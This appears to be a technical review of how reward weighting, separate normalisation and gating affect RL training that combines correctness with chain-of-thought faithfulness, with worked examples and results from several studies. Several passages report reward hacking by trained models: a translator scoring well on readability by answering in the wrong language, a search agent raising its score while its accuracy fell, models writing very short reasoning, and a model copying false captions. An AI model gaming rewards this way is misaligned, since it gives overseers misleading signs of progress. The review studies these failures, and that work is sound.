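ORPG's model reasoned more briefly than the untrained model and was slightly more accurate, so it was possible to improve on both, although the GRPO run alone might suggest that shorter reasoning lowers accuracy. ORPG handled conflicting gradients differently, but it also compared lengths only among correct rollouts, so the gradient method may not fully explain the result. The GRPO model's reasoning was much shorter still, and there may be a real trade-off at that length. *OrderGrad* reports a more extreme failure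 with a similar pair of rewards, in which GRPO collapsed into short, poor answers.

REMUL's own final model makes the same point for faithfulness. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Final | Correctness only | Hint attribution: untrained | Final | Faithfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51.3 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 51.5 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 60.4 |

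The final models beat the untrained ones on both measures, although not on every benchmark. Phi's accuracy on MuSR, for instance, fell from 72.3% to 71.6%. The most secure gains are in accuracy on ZebraLogicBench, where Qwen3 improved by 3.1 points and Phi by 3.2, well above the typical chance difference. The evidence for improved faithfulness is weaker, because Qwen3's hint attribution rose by 2.8 points there, against a typical chance difference of just under two. If the gains are real, the joint run's stall doesn't prove that correctness and faithfulness are incompatible, since a model could improve on both.

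Others expect a lasting loss of performance. Sivakumaran and colleagues themselves cite several works on a tension between performance and interpretability, including one by Kenny and Shah (2024) whose title predicts that regulating language models with interpretability "will likely result in a performance trade-off". One argument for this view is that a model free to reason in any style can still choose a readable one, so requiring readability can never raise the best possible accuracy and may lower it.

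That argument applies to the best possible model, and training runs usually stop well short of it. Before then, a reward for good reasoning can help a model find right answers, as seems to have happened in *GRACE*. So even if faithfulness permanently limits accuracy, that limit may not be what held back REMUL's joint run. The final REMUL models are still about 1 and 1.5 points less accurate than the correctness-only ones. Their extra faithfulness could make that gap unavoidable, or better training might close it.

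## Can reward weights or separate normalisation restore both signals?

The simplest fixes keep both rewards in one run and change only how much each counts. They should work if one reward outweighs the other because its scores vary more, but they can do little if the two rewards rank the rollouts in opposite orders. Nobody has tried these fixes on REMUL's pair of rewards. The experiments below used rewards for format, length, readability or working code, not faithfulness, so this section relies on arithmetic to apply their results to REMUL.

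### What a fixed weight can change

The simplest fix multiplies each reward by a constant before adding:

> total = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × faithfulness

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so only the ratio of the weights matters. REMUL's λ sets that ratio.

Take the earlier group of five in which one listener disagreed. The first two answers are right, the other three are wrong, and the match counts are 5, 5, 8, 8 and 7. If a right answer earns *w* points and each match earns one, the covariances with the total are:

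> correctness: 0.24*w* − 0.64
>
> matches: 1.84 − 0.64*w*

The update favours correctness only if *w* is above 2.67, and it favours listener agreement only if *w* is below 2.88. Outside that narrow band, the update pushes one of the two rewards down. With *w* at 6, the advantages are 1.20, 1.20, −0.60, −0.60 and −1.20, which clearly favour right answers and just as clearly discourage listener agreement. The band is wider when the rewards conflict less, and if they are uncorrelated, any positive weight favours both.

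Raising λ has no effect in groups where all five answers are right or all are wrong, because the match counts alone determine those updates. That is a problem if such groups are why correctness was crowded out in REMUL.

The studies of faithfulness rewards described earlier differ on how large the weight can safely be, so developers probably have to tune it for each reward and task.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixed weights also can't reach every compromise. Suppose training could end at one of three models, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two rewards. With equal weights, the compromise model totals 8 and the other two total 10. With unequal weights, one of the other two has an even larger lead. No choice of weights gives the compromise the highest total, even if it is the model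 the developer wants.

### What separate normalisation can change

Separate normalisation scales each reward within its group before adding:

> advantage from one reward = (rollout's score − group mean of that reward) / group standard deviation of that reward
>
> combined advantage = w₁ × advantage from correctness + w₂ × advantage from faithfulness

Ichihara and colleagues use this method with equal weights and call it MO-GRPO. In GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues allow unequal weights. The weights have to be applied after each reward is scaled, because dividing by the standard deviation would erase a weight applied to the raw reward. GDPO also subtracts the batch mean from the combined advantages and divides by the batch standard deviation, so that updates don't grow as more rewards are added. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

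Dividing by a standard deviation amounts to setting a new weight for every group. For two equally weighted rewards whose correlation in the group is ρ, the general result in *MO-GRPO* simplifies to:

> correlation of either reward with the combined advantage = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Separate normalisation removes the effect of the rewards' original scales. In the earlier example, where faithfulness scores are uncorrelated with correctness scores and vary three times as much, it would make REMUL's 59 updates equivalent to about 42 correctness-only updates instead of 19. If the difference in scale caused the stall, separate normalisation should largely fix it.

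If the rewards are opposed, the formula gives little to either. At ρ = −0.9 the correlation is 0.22, and at −1 it is zero. In the group of five, ρ is −0.96:

| Rollout | Answer | Matches | Advantage from correctness | Advantage from matches | Combined | Ordinary GRPO, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 5 | 1.22 | −1.18 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Right | 5 | 1.22 | −1.18 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Wrong | 8 | −0.82 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
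| 4 | Wrong | 8 | −0.82 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Wrong | 7 | −0.82 | 0.29 | −0.52 | −2 |

The right answers have an average advantage of 0.05 and the wrong ones −0.03, a gap of 0.08 compared with 2.04 in correctness-only training. Two of the wrong answers still get a larger advantage than the right ones. Changing the weights wouldn't restore both signals. Scaling has already put the weight inside the narrow band, with one right answer counting as much as 2.77 matches, and any change from there would strengthen one signal and weaken the other.

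Separate normalisation treats this near-tie more sensibly than GRPO, which gave the dissenting rollout an advantage of −2 and the group a full-sized update. The group's combined advantages are small, and they stay small relative to other groups' because GDPO's last step divides all the advantages in the batch by the same number.

For the same reason, weights have an effect in GDPO in cases where they have none in GRPO. If all of a group's answers are correct, a faithfulness weight of 0.25 shrinks the group's advantages to a quarter of their size, and they stay small compared with those of groups that have both correct and incorrect answers. If groups whose responses differed only in listener matches crowded out the correctness signal in REMUL, GDPO with a low faithfulness weight would be a better fix than a higher λ.

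Separate normalisation can inflate a trivial difference in one reward. Suppose two answers out of five are right, and one of the right answers has a match count of 8 while the other four answers have 9. Under REMUL's printed formula, ordinary GRPO gives that right answer an advantage of 0.79 and each wrong answer −0.79. With separate normalisation, the right answer gets −0.78 and each wrong answer −0.32, so one listener's disagreement gives a right answer the lowest advantage in the group. If REMUL's listeners are noisy, as they may be, this could happen often once most chains of thought earn nearly full marks.

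### Tool calls

The most secure evidence for GDPO comes from training models to call software tools, because Liu, Dong and colleagues ran each version five times. The model earned 0 or 1 for using the required format and between −3 and 3 for calling the right tools with the right parameters. Training lasted 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. These are the five-run averages on a public test of tool use:

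| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both rewards with both models, though its lead on format with the larger model was only 0.6 points. GRPO had not stalled on either reward, so GDPO improved joint training that was already working.

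Removing the standard deviation from GRPO caused a much worse failure. The correctness reward rose about as high as it did with GDPO, but the model never learned the format. A likely reason is that correctness spans six points and format only one, so a group whose rollouts differ only in format produces a small update unless something scales it up. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies one listener's disagreement, but in standard GRPO it may also have kept the format signal large enough to learn from.

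### How an easy reward crowds out a hard one

In the mathematics experiments, one reward was much easier to earn than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

The curves for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, show the crowding out. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward rose close to its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

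REMUL's curves look similar in that one reward rose while the other made no progress. But here the correctness reward recovered from its early dip, whereas REMUL's run ended after about 59 updates. If a run with a length limit had also ended that early, it would have stopped during the dip, and a developer could easily have concluded that the two rewards were incompatible.

The table gives percentages for the untrained model, GRPO and GDPO, in that order. The average covers five mathematics tests, including AIME.

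| Model | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7, 51.8, 55.0 | 29.8, 23.1, 29.4 | 91.5, 10.8, 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0, 68.3, 68.9 | 55.4, 50.2, 53.1 | 85.6, 2.1, 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8, 70.6, 70.9 | 63.7, 54.6, 56.9 | 71.3, 2.5, 0.1 |

GDPO's lead in average accuracy is 3.2 points for the smallest model but only 0.6 and 0.3 points for the others. On AIME it leads by two to six points, but each model is still less accurate than before training. These AIME gaps are also uncertain because the test has only 30 questions. A gap of 2.9 points is less than one question, although averaging over 16 attempts per question removes some of the noise. Unlike the tool-calling results, the AIME results aren't averaged over repeated training runs.

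GDPO reduced over-length answers in all three models, which follows from the formula. Suppose half of the 16 answers are right and only one, a right answer, exceeds the length limit. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as a short wrong answer. With separate normalisation, before the batch-wide step, it gets −2.87 and a short wrong answer gets −0.74. Separate normalisation penalises each violation more as violations become rarer. The method can therefore increase the pressure from an easy reward that the model has almost mastered, which makes it an odd remedy for crowding out. This effect doesn't explain why accuracy also improved.

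Lowering the weight of the easy reward had surprisingly little effect until the cut was large. For the 7B model, Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and cut the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-length AIME answers changed by less than half a point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with GDPO. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't reliably increase it. Violations clearly rose only at 0.25, on AIME with both methods and on the easier MATH test with GDPO.

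They conclude that a weight has the intended effect only if it makes up for the difference in difficulty between the rewards. Any positive weight on the length reward also still ranks a short correct answer above a long correct one, which probably matters too. A smaller weight weakens the pressure toward short answers without reversing it, and 500 steps is plenty of time for an easy reward to reach its maximum.

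Giving the 7B model the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Its AIME accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of over-length answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain may come from longer answers on hard problems. With GRPO, the same change raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and over-length answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Across all five tests, the change added 1.4 points to GDPO's average accuracy and nothing to GRPO's. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, with length violations rising steadily as the length weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

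Liu, Dong and colleagues then trained the 7B model to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO passed an average of 63.4% of test cases across four benchmarks and GRPO passed 60.9%. When they added a reward for running without errors, the pass rates were nearly identical, at 62.0% and 61.9%. GDPO's programs had fewer errors and broke the length limit less often on all four benchmarks, so separate normalisation helped only the secondary rewards in this case.

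### Translation, where scale was the problem

Ichihara and colleagues began with an artificial task that isolates the effect of reward scale. A small network chooses among 50 options, and three rewards score each choice. On average, the rewards nearly agree on which options are good, but their noise has standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Over five seeds, GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The experiment tests whether noise hides a signal, but it can't test whether a method balances conflicting goals, because essentially the same option is best for every reward.

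In more realistic experiments, they trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The judge column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

| Model and method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
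| GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability scores varied more within a group, so GRPO optimised for them and made the translations less accurate. The Llama model scored well on Japanese readability by answering in English instead of Japanese. MO-GRPO raised or maintained both scores for all three models.

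The Sarashina result is the best example of a restored signal. Trained on the accuracy score alone, the model reached 0.70. With MO-GRPO, it reached 0.69 and its output became more readable. REMUL's joint run did not retain comparable gains.

Two further checks suggest that a developer doesn't always need per-group scaling. In one, the researchers estimated each reward's mean and variance before training and kept them fixed. This prevented the model from over-optimising readability almost as well as MO-GRPO did. Fixed scales would also prevent the problem in the example with match counts of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9, because the effect of a single disagreement would stay small. However, the researchers warn that fixed scales can be unstable because reward statistics differ between types of text.

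In the other check, the researchers fixed the reward itself. With the original reward for translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for answering in the wrong language cut these shares to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates were then close, at 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Much of the advantage of separate normalisation had depended on a loophole in one reward.

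When the rewards conflicted, separate normalisation barely changed either score. For general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that tends to be higher for long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which normalises the rewards separately, ended at 5.51 and 0.44. With Llama, MO-GRPO left the length score unchanged and raised the quality score from 5.26 to 5.28.

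Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both goals matter, but a developer who wanted both to improve would call it a stall. If REMUL's rewards conflict as strongly, separate normalisation could limit gains in faithfulness too, instead of allowing correctness to improve.

### Later comparisons

Other groups have since compared separate normalisation with ordinary GRPO, and the gains are much less consistent than in GDPO's own experiments. Hu and colleagues used GDPO as a baseline when they used seven rewards to train models to write code. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GDPO on science questions with rewards for format and accuracy.

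*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposed the same scaling without GDPO's batch-wide step. Its model identifies aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs, and is trained with rewards for format and accuracy. Ye and colleagues applied GDPO to image captioning, scoring precision, coverage and language separately.

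| Comparison | Model | Ordinary GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, programs that pass all tests, four benchmarks | 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Liang and colleagues, accuracy, two science tests | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 48.7% | 48.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% | 56.4% |
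| Zhu and colleagues, accuracy, three image sets | Qwen2-VL-2B, all parameters trained | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| | Qwen2-VL-2B, small added modules trained | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, caption accuracy and detail score | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38.0 | 52.0 |

In the coding comparison, GDPO was visibly ahead only at 7B. In the science comparison, accuracy barely changed. Liang and colleagues report a higher overall score for GDPO on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, at 45.0 versus 41.4, but the increase comes from more answers in the right format.

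The captioning result is far larger than the others. The model scored 43.3 before training, so ordinary GRPO lowered its score and GDPO raised it. Two other caption benchmarks show the same pattern. The rewards here are three continuous scores with different ranges of variation, which is the case where a plain sum should work worst. But the comparison covers only one model, and Ye and colleagues ran it to check one part of their method, not to study normalisation.

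Hu and colleagues got better coding results from their own method, CorrGRPO, with averages from 28.1% at 0.5B to 51.5% at 7B. It leaves the summed reward alone and changes only what GRPO divides it by:

> CorrGRPO advantage = (rollout's total − group mean of the totals) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Like GRPO's divisor, this one can change how much a group counts but not which of its rollouts are favoured. In the group of five, the four tied rollouts would still tie, so the method couldn't restore the credit for correctness that was lost within a group. Its coding gains, if they hold up, suggest that the balance between groups matters as well.

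The clearest negative result comes from *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs. Verma trained a search agent on a combined score for answer quality, grounding, cost, redundant searches and unnecessary actions. Of the rewards used in these tests, the grounding score is the closest to a faithfulness reward. Four variants with separately scaled rewards all did worse than a version with a summed reward in which the other scores depended on correctness. This is weak evidence, because the variants also differed in other ways, one crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory.

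Dilution, which Verma also mentions, is a better explanation than Verma's argument that separately scaled signals contradict each other when the rewards move together. For two positively correlated rewards, the formula implies the opposite, since each reward's correlation with the advantage, √((1 + ρ) / 2), grows with ρ. With five equally weighted, uncorrelated rewards, that correlation is only 1/√5, or 0.45. Equal weights are a poor choice if the developer cares mostly about one reward.

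### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight puts the same emphasis on a reward even after the model has mastered it. Adaptive weights are meant to shift that emphasis to other rewards. Lu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

One method tracks the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on every goal. If a new checkpoint extends this frontier on validation questions, the method increases the rewards for the next step:

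> multiplier = 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(growth of the frontier)

The growth is the extra volume of score combinations that the checkpoints now match or beat. The multiplier applies equally to every reward and every rollout, so it can't change the balance between the rewards. In standard GRPO it has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The GRPO results were accordingly mixed, with accuracy rising slightly for two sets of starting weights and falling slightly for the third.

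The other method does change the balance. After each step it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradients, then rescales the weights to sum to 1:

> factor for reward *k* = exp(*s* × influence of *k*)
>
> influence of *k* = gradient of *k* · sum of all the gradients

Here *s* sets how fast the weights change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the other rewards' gradients. In tests with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, simple rules scored accuracy, conciseness and clearly laid-out steps as 0 or 1 each. The conciseness weight quickly fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

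With GRPO, the frontier checkpoints trained with changing weights averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. Three sets of fixed weights gave 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy, 831 to 861 tokens and clarity scores of 0.95 to 0.96. Changing the weights made answers shorter and clearer without lowering accuracy. This is a good result for rewards that are compatible but differ in difficulty.

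The rule could easily make a stall like REMUL's worse. To a first approximation, a reward's influence is how much it would improve from a step on the unweighted sum. In the earlier example with gradients (2, 1) for correctness and (−3, 1) for faithfulness, the influences are 0 and 5. The rule would shift weight from correctness, which has stalled, to faithfulness, which is already improving. Correctness would regain weight only if the faithfulness gradient shrank as faithfulness approached its maximum.

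A developer can also set the schedule in advance. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) combines GDPO with a weight that gradually increases one reward's influence. VERITAS used a similar schedule with a faithfulness reward, which shifted the trade-off towards accuracy but did not remove it.

Lu and colleagues found the same limit when they trained Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same three goals. Accuracy consistently fell as answers got shorter, and changing the weights helped little. They suspect that these models had either little left to gain or too little capacity to improve on every goal at once, and they doubt that post-training can easily fix either problem.

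## Does it help to reward faithfulness only when the answer is right?

Changing weights or scales does little when two rewards rank the rollouts in opposite orders. A gated reward avoids the conflict by paying for faithfulness only if the answer is right, as GDPO's more successful length reward did for short answers. With REMUL's printed weights, a gated version would be:

> gated total = 3 + listener matches if the answer is right, otherwise 0

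A wrong answer earns up to 9 points in the plain sum if the listeners can follow its reasoning, but it earns nothing with the gate.

### What the gate does to a group of five

In the first invented group, two right answers had five matches each and three wrong answers had eight each, so every rollout totalled 8 and there was no update. If matches count only when the answer is right, the totals become 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The right answers then get advantages of 1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82, the same as in training on correctness alone.

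The other group, with match counts of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, also gives a faithfulness signal:

| Rollout | Answer | Matches | Plain total | Plain advantage | Gated total | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 4 | 7 | −1.12 | 7 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Right | 6 | 9 | 1.12 | 9 | 1.46 |
| 3 | Wrong | 7 | 7 | −1.12 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 4 | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 5 | Wrong | 9 | 9 | 1.12 | 0 | −0.81 |

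Both right answers now score higher than every wrong one, and the one that listeners follow more easily gets the larger advantage. The update now treats the wrong answers the same, although their match counts differ.

A gated total can't favour wrong answers over right ones, but it can still discourage a particular right answer. If four of the five answers are right and have 9, 9, 9 and 0 matches, the right answer with 0 matches gets an advantage of −0.92.

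The gate also changes nothing in a group where every answer is right, because the update still depends only on the match counts. Gating should therefore fix REMUL's stall if persuasive wrong answers caused it, but not if the cause was easy questions, where correctness has no effect on the update. This prediction is based only on arithmetic, since Sivakumaran and colleagues report no gated run.

### CRoS, a gated reward for reasoning that affects the answer

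Yu, Chen and colleagues tested gating with an actual faithfulness reward. Their method, CRoS, scores a chain of thought by how much less likely its answer becomes when the steps are out of order:

1. Split the chain of thought into steps at the line breaks.
2. Shuffle the steps twice, rejecting any order too close to the original.
3. Use a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, first after the original text and then after each shuffled version.
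4. Subtract the shuffled average from the original.

> causal score = log-probability after the original − average log-probability after the shuffled versions

Freezing the copy keeps the measure stable during training, but the score then reflects how the starting model uses the text. If the trained model comes to use its reasoning differently, the score won't capture the change.

The size of these scores depends on how confident the frozen model is about a question, so the same difference can be large for one question and trivial for another. CRoS therefore ranks the right answers within each group by score, spaces the ranks evenly from −1 to 1, and multiplies them by a weight of 0.3. For example, four right answers get bonuses of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 on top of the 1 point for being right. Wrong answers get no bonus, and neither does a group's only right answer.

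Ranking also helps because the bonuses sum to zero across the right answers, so they have no covariance with correctness. If four of eight answers are right, the formula from *MO-GRPO* gives correctness a correlation of 0.95 with the advantage when the bonus has a weight of 0.3, and 0.69 when it has a weight of 1. These figures leave out a small format reward that every run shared. The drawback is that ranks don't reflect how close the scores are, so two right answers with almost identical causal scores still get bonuses of −0.3 and 0.3.

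With raw scores and a weight of 1, accuracy on unseen puzzles averaged 34.5% across five difficulty levels, below the 38.0% from correctness-only training. Using ranks instead of raw scores raised it to 39.8%, and lowering the weight to 0.3 raised it further to 41.3%.

In the main experiment, Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for 300 updates with eight rollouts per question. In the training puzzles, the model answered questions about relationships between people or filled in a grid of numbers with given row and column sums. They also trained models with four older faithfulness scores, which they gated as well. The table gives percentages at the default difficulty. They tested the models on unseen puzzles, first with 500 questions and then with 2,500.

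| Reward added to correctness | Trained puzzles | Unseen, 500 | Unseen, 2,500 | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 20.2 |
| None | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Answer changes after truncation | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| Causal importance | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.7 |
| Answer changes after inserted mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| Sufficiency | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
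| CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 34.0 |

Correctness did not stall in any of these runs. On the trained puzzles, every joint model finished within 3.5 points of the correctness-only model, a smaller gap than chance typically produces on 200 questions. CRoS matched the correctness-only model's score exactly and raised hint acknowledgement well above the untrained model's level.

The accuracy gain on unseen puzzles is less certain. CRoS led correctness-only training by 5.0 points on the smaller test but by 1.3 on the larger one, about the difference chance would typically produce. Averaged over five difficulty levels, CRoS scored 40.2% on the larger test and correctness-only training scored 38.5%. A 12-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6% with CRoS and 50.6% with correctness-only training, again across difficulty levels. CRoS evidently didn't reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly,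 but the tables give one result per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The other rows show that a gate can't make up for a poor measure of faithfulness. The rewards based on truncation lowered accuracy on unseen puzzles by eight or nine points, and average reasoning length fell from 1,890 tokens to 350 or less. A model can score well on such a reward by writing so little that its answer is close to a guess, since a guess changes easily. Even with the same ranking and weight as CRoS, causal importance reached 34.1%, compared with 38.0% for correctness-only training. The gated bonus in *Why2Speak* also failed to improve faithfulness.

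Sufficiency, which uses a frozen copy of Gemma as its verifier, is the closest of these scores to REMUL's listener reward. Even with the gate, hint acknowledgement fell to 13.3%. A gated listener reward might therefore avoid the stall without making the model acknowledge hints more often. None of the ablations removes the gate, so its contribution to CRoS's result is unknown.

### A search agent that earned points for looking diligent

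In REMUL's joint run, the correctness curve was flat. Simply adding the rewards together can also make the total score rise while accuracy falls, which is easier to miss. Verma describes this in the 4-billion-parameter search agent mentioned earlier. Its score was the sum of F1 (word overlap with the reference answer), a reward for support from the retrieved passages, and penalties for wasteful or invalid searches.

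After 500 updates, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By update 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The agent was making about one query per question and scoring about 88% on support from the passages. The run collapsed at update 1,302, with overlong and cut-off responses. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at update 1,416.

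Verma's diagnosis is that the behaviour terms counted whether or not the answer was right, and good behaviour was easier to learn than right answers. New weights would only have changed which mix of behaviours earned the most, so Verma changed the form of the reward:

> reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The multiplier on the behaviour terms is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a partly right answer gets partial credit for good behaviour.

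Verma also argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. A smooth gate is useful because it gives partial credit, and that benefit disappears if correctness is scored as 0 or 1.

Because the penalty is gated under this formula, an agent that gives a completely wrong answer receives no extra penalty, however many searches it wasted. To discourage waste on failed questions, a developer would have to leave that penalty outside the gate.

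Without the gate, a run with the same terms kept going but performed worse, and a run with F1 alone collapsed into repeated searching. These comparisons favour the gated reward, but the accuracy figures aren't very reliable. Two evaluations of one later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't explained the discrepancy, which is larger than the fall attributed to the plain sum. Also, the support term scores the answer against retrieved documents, so it doesn't reward a faithful chain of thought.

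### When unfaithful reasoning cancels the reward for a right answer

CRoS always rewards a right answer and adds or subtracts a small amount for the reasoning. A stricter design, a veto, withholds the correctness reward unless the reasoning passes a check. This can remove the correctness signal altogether. For example, if the veto required six listener matches, both right answers in the first group of five would fail, every total reward would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from that group.

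Zhao and colleagues used a veto on image questions, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 questions about spatial relations and counting, along with 2,100 geometry problems. They used eight rollouts per question and five passes through the data, according to the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. The judge model that checks consistency and two other judges all agreed on 89% to 94% of cases.

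When Zhao and colleagues rewarded right answers alone, accuracy rose on five benchmarks, but agreement between reasoning and answer generally declined. They then rewarded a right answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. Accuracy and the share of answers that were both right and consistent now stayed close together. On ordinary questions, that share was generally higher than when they rewarded right answers alone. They plot these results but don't tabulate them, and they warn that the random seed sometimes mattered more than the training data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

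They also tried to make the model resist misleading text. They altered 40% of the training prompts by adding, in equal parts, a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct opening to the reasoning or a wrong opening. With the ordinary correctness reward, the model learned to cope much better with wrong captions, sometimes by describing the image afresh. But when they combined the altered prompts with the veto, training became unstable and the model's output often collapsed.

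In one test question, the models had to identify what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and a false caption gave the answer as celery sticks. The model trained with the veto repeated the caption's answer, while the model trained without the veto examined the image and answered carrot sticks.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the veto made copying too rewarding, since copying a correct caption gives an answer that is right and consistent with the reasoning. As an invented example, suppose a model that examines the image is right on 80% of captioned questions, but its reasoning agrees with its answer in only three quarters of those cases. A model that copies the caption is right half the time and always consistent.

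| Strategy | Average reward, correctness only | Average reward, with veto |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the image | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Copy the caption | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The veto cuts the advantage of examining the image over copying from 0.3 to 0.1. If the reasoning were consistent less often at the start of training, copying would have the advantage.

A bonus for consistency worked better on video questions, though the training data contained no misleading text. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) started from the same 7B model. It gave full reward for every right answer, plus a bonus of 0.5 if a slowly updated copy of the model assigned that answer a high enough probability given the reasoning, compared with the other right answers in the group. Consistency rose from 70.0% to 82.4%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on three test sets. These gains compare runs without a penalty for drifting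 from the original model. The paper's larger headline gain in consistency, from 57.9%, includes the effect of removing that penalty.

Chen and colleagues partly removed the gate in one variant, giving the bonus whenever the copy reached the right answer from the reasoning, even if the rollout's own answer was wrong. Consistency rose further, to 86.4%, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points compared with the run that had no bonus. This fits the idea that gating protects accuracy but somewhat limits faithfulness. However, the variant also used freshly sampled answers, and Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the resulting noise.

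Parekh and Goyal (2026) applied a veto to text reasoning in *Drop the Act*. They trained a small classifier to detect padding, where a model keeps writing after it could already give the right answer. During training, rollouts with too much padding received no reward and had no direct influence on the update. On programming problems, the share of flagged rollouts fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, and a separate judge that never saw the classifier's scores also rated the reasoning as more faithful. The number of problems solved fell from 28 to 24 out of 131, which could easily be chance. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. So a veto doesn't always harm correctness, but padding is a narrower fault than unfaithful reasoning.

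### What the gate gives up

If every answer in a group is wrong, a gated reward gives the model no training signal about faithfulness. Ranking right answers by faithfulness requires at least two of them. In REMUL's groups of five, at least two answers would be right 81% of the time at a 50% success rate and 47% of the time at 30%.

In CRoS, Gemma solved only 2% of the training puzzles at first. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 85% of its groups of eight answers had no right answer, and only about 1% had the two or more needed for a faithfulness signal. With 32 questions per update, that is about one such group every three updates. At the final accuracy of 34.5%, 82% of groups would have had two or more right answers.

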